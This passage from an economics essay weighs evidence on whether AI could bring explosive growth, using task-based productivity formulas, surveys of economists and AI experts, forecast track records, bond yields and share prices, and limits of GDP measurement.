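The index also leaves out much of what makes up a job. Each project comes with a complete brief and files, so nobody has to find out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or talking with the client, and the index contains no physical work. It doesn't count the cost of checking which results are good.

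Suppose a firm has 100 projects that freelancers would do for 600 dollars each. It tries AI first, pays 60 dollars to check each result and hires freelancers to redo the failures. If the AI succeeds on 2.5 percent of the projects, the firm spends 64,500 dollars, more than the 60,000 it would have paid without AI. If the AI succeeds on 41.3 percent, the firm spends about 41,200 dollars and saves nearly a third, not counting what it pays for the AI. So an agent can improve for years without being useful to the firm, then quickly become worth using. The lack of an effect up to September is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to freelance and office work over the next few years.

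### Ten-year estimates as multiplication

Some of the best-known estimates of AI's effect on growth come from multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks AI can help with, the share of those worth automating within ten years, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of all costs. The first row of the table uses Acemoglu's 2024 inputs.

| Inputs | Tasks AI can help with | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | Labour's share of costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
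|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20 percent | 23 percent | 27 percent | 57 percent | 0.7 percent |
| A higher example | 60 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent | 57 percent | 6.8 percent |
| The most the formula allows | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 57 percent | 57 percent |

Acemoglu's result is 0.07 percentage points a year. In an estimate published the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with higher inputs and got about 0.7 points a year, close to the figure in the second row.

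Advances in AI have made three of Acemoglu's four inputs out of date, and only labour's share of costs is still roughly right. The 20 percent came from ratings of which tasks the language models of early 2023 could speed up, before agents could complete projects lasting several days. The 23 percent came from the study of computer vision by Svanberg and others, in which firms paid for a separate system for each job. The 27 percent was the average from two experiments with early AI tools, one in customer service and one in writing.

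Newer estimates are mostly higher, but still far from explosive growth. The OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States and Britain. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, or a little under 0.5 points a year. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 points a year for a decade if everyone adopted them. It later reduced this to about 1 point to allow for tasks the AI failed. At the low end, Karger and colleagues cite Alexander Arnon's projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5 percent in total by 2035.

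But the formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever AI can do. Even the last row, which assumes that machines do every task at no cost, gives only 4.6 percent a year. The formula is a good approximation for small savings, but it leaves out the extra machines that large savings would pay for, which drive the acceleration in the full-automation models. These estimates are useful for judging the next few years of AI assistance, but they shouldn't count as evidence against Binder's calculation.

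### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed survey of growth forecasts, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It asked for forecasts of annualized real GDP growth in the United States from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and from 2045 to 2050. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public.

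People gave one forecast based on everything they believed, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI beats all freelance programmers, runs companies as well as very good chief executives, and controls robots that can do the full range of work in advanced factories. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
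|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. They forecast 3.5 percent annual growth in that scenario, which is close to the average of about 4 percent between 1951 and 1973 but far from explosive. They mostly attributed this to slow adoption, an ageing population, political conflict, and shortages of energy and chips.

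Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had more than 15 years to adopt such robots. The rapid scenario, however, falls slightly short of full automation. The survey counts a task as inexpensive if the computing costs no more than a person's salary, excluding the price of the robot. So someone could expect 3.5 percent growth because robots stay expensive, and still accept Binder's figure for an economy where robots are cheap.

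The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. For the late 2040s with rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave a growth range of 1 to 7 percent and the typical AI expert gave 2.3 to 9.3 percent, each with a one in ten chance of growth above the top of the range. Karger and colleagues asked anyone who forecast growth above 30 percent to check for a typing error, although nobody had to change an answer. This check would hardly affect a median, but it shows how unusual the researchers considered explosive growth.

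Karger and colleagues' survey took about eight hours, and only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers adjusted for experience and region. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s from 4.0 to 3.5 percent in the scenario with rapid AI progress.

### How accurate have forecasts been?

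Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

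Some forecasting records are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for five tests were mostly close, with one large miss: forecasters expected a score of 62 percent, and AI scored 82 percent. Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

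Forecasts for the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The economy changed about as little as most people expected even though AI improved faster than they expected, which gives some support to the economists' view that better AI takes a long time to affect growth. But 18 months is a very short test, and hardly anyone predicted that growth would accelerate sharply this early.

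### What investors seem to expect

If people expected to be much richer soon, they would want to borrow now and would see less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023 and concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy within the next few decades. Ramsey's formula, used earlier to estimate how much people would reinvest, can also give the interest rate:

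$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 0.01 and η is 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year implies an interest rate of 4 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 46 percent. In 2025, inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds paid only about 2 percent.

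These rates are strong evidence that investors weren't confident of explosive growth within ten years, but they don't rule out a smaller chance of it. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30 percent after eight years, the formula would give a ten-year bond a yield of about 11 percent. If they saw only a 10 percent chance of this, the yield would rise from 4 percent to just 4.5 percent. Inflation policy, government debt or a war could easily move the yield by that much. The formula is also only a rough guide, because the rate it gives for ordinary growth is twice what bonds actually paid.

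Share prices are harder to interpret. Nvidia has been worth about $5 trillion. For its owners to earn 5 percent a year from steady profits, it would need to make $250 billion annually, about 0.2 percent of world output. A very successful company could do that in an ordinary economy. Explosive growth also wouldn't necessarily raise share prices much, because it would raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today.

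Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributes a large fall in early November to doubts about financing, returns on AI spending and future data centre construction. Those doubts concern profits over the next few years. Even if investors lose their money, the country can keep the infrastructure they funded, as it can after a railway boom.

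### Could GDP miss an acceleration?

Statisticians calculate real GDP by adjusting spending for price changes, so errors in measured prices cause errors in measured growth. If a design service halves its price and customers spend the same amount, they get twice as many designs. Statisticians will record that doubling if they notice that the price has halved, but they may record no growth if they treat the cheaper version as a different product.

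New products cause a similar problem, because they have no price from the year before. The economist William Nordhaus studied the cost of light from candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs. He found that conventional price indexes had missed a roughly thousandfold fall in that cost over two centuries, because each new kind of lamp entered the index as if it were no better than the old one.

Free services may hardly appear in GDP. Suppose someone stops paying an accountant 300 dollars a year, gets the same advice from a free chatbot and spends the money on restaurant meals. GDP stays about the same, although the person now has both the advice and the meals. In a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical American Facebook user wanted about 48 dollars to give up Facebook for a month, even though it cost nothing to use.

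Even when statisticians make no mistakes, GDP can rise slowly because very cheap products have little weight in it. Suppose machine-made designs start at 10 percent of spending and their quantity doubles three times while everything else stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between designs and other products is 0.3, the first doubling raises GDP by 3.6 percent, the second by 0.7 percent and the third by 0.2 percent. The country has eight times as many designs, but GDP is only about 5 percent higher. That small increase is mostly accurate, because people who already have plenty of designs gain little from more.

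Errors in measuring prices and new products are too small to hide explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues estimated that US statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013 because of how they handled new products. An error of that size could hide most of AI's likely effect so far, but if the number of steel mills and power stations were doubling every year or two, a simple count would show it.

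### Slow growth now, fast growth later?

Conversable Economist notes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet average incomes have kept growing by about 2 percent a year. Jones expects that the large gains from AI will also come only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. If so, growth should look ordinary now whether or not it rises sharply later.

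Today's ordinary growth is only weak evidence against a later explosion. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that growth will explode by 2050. They also think there would be a 20 percent chance of growth already being above 5 percent if an explosion were coming, and a 2 percent chance if it weren't. Seeing that growth is not above 5 percent should lower their estimate of an explosion from 50 to 45 percent.

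Ordinary growth is much stronger evidence against models that predict a very early takeoff than against models that predict a later one. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, while the IMF expects 3.4 percent. Ordinary growth also counts against the idea that AI like today's, which still needs people to direct and check much of its work, can produce explosive growth by itself.

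Manufacturing would give a clearer test of Binder's calculation, but nobody yet sells robots that can do every factory job for less than a worker's wage. If firms could buy such robots, and factory output was still growing by only 0.1 percent a year five years later, the calculation would almost certainly be wrong.
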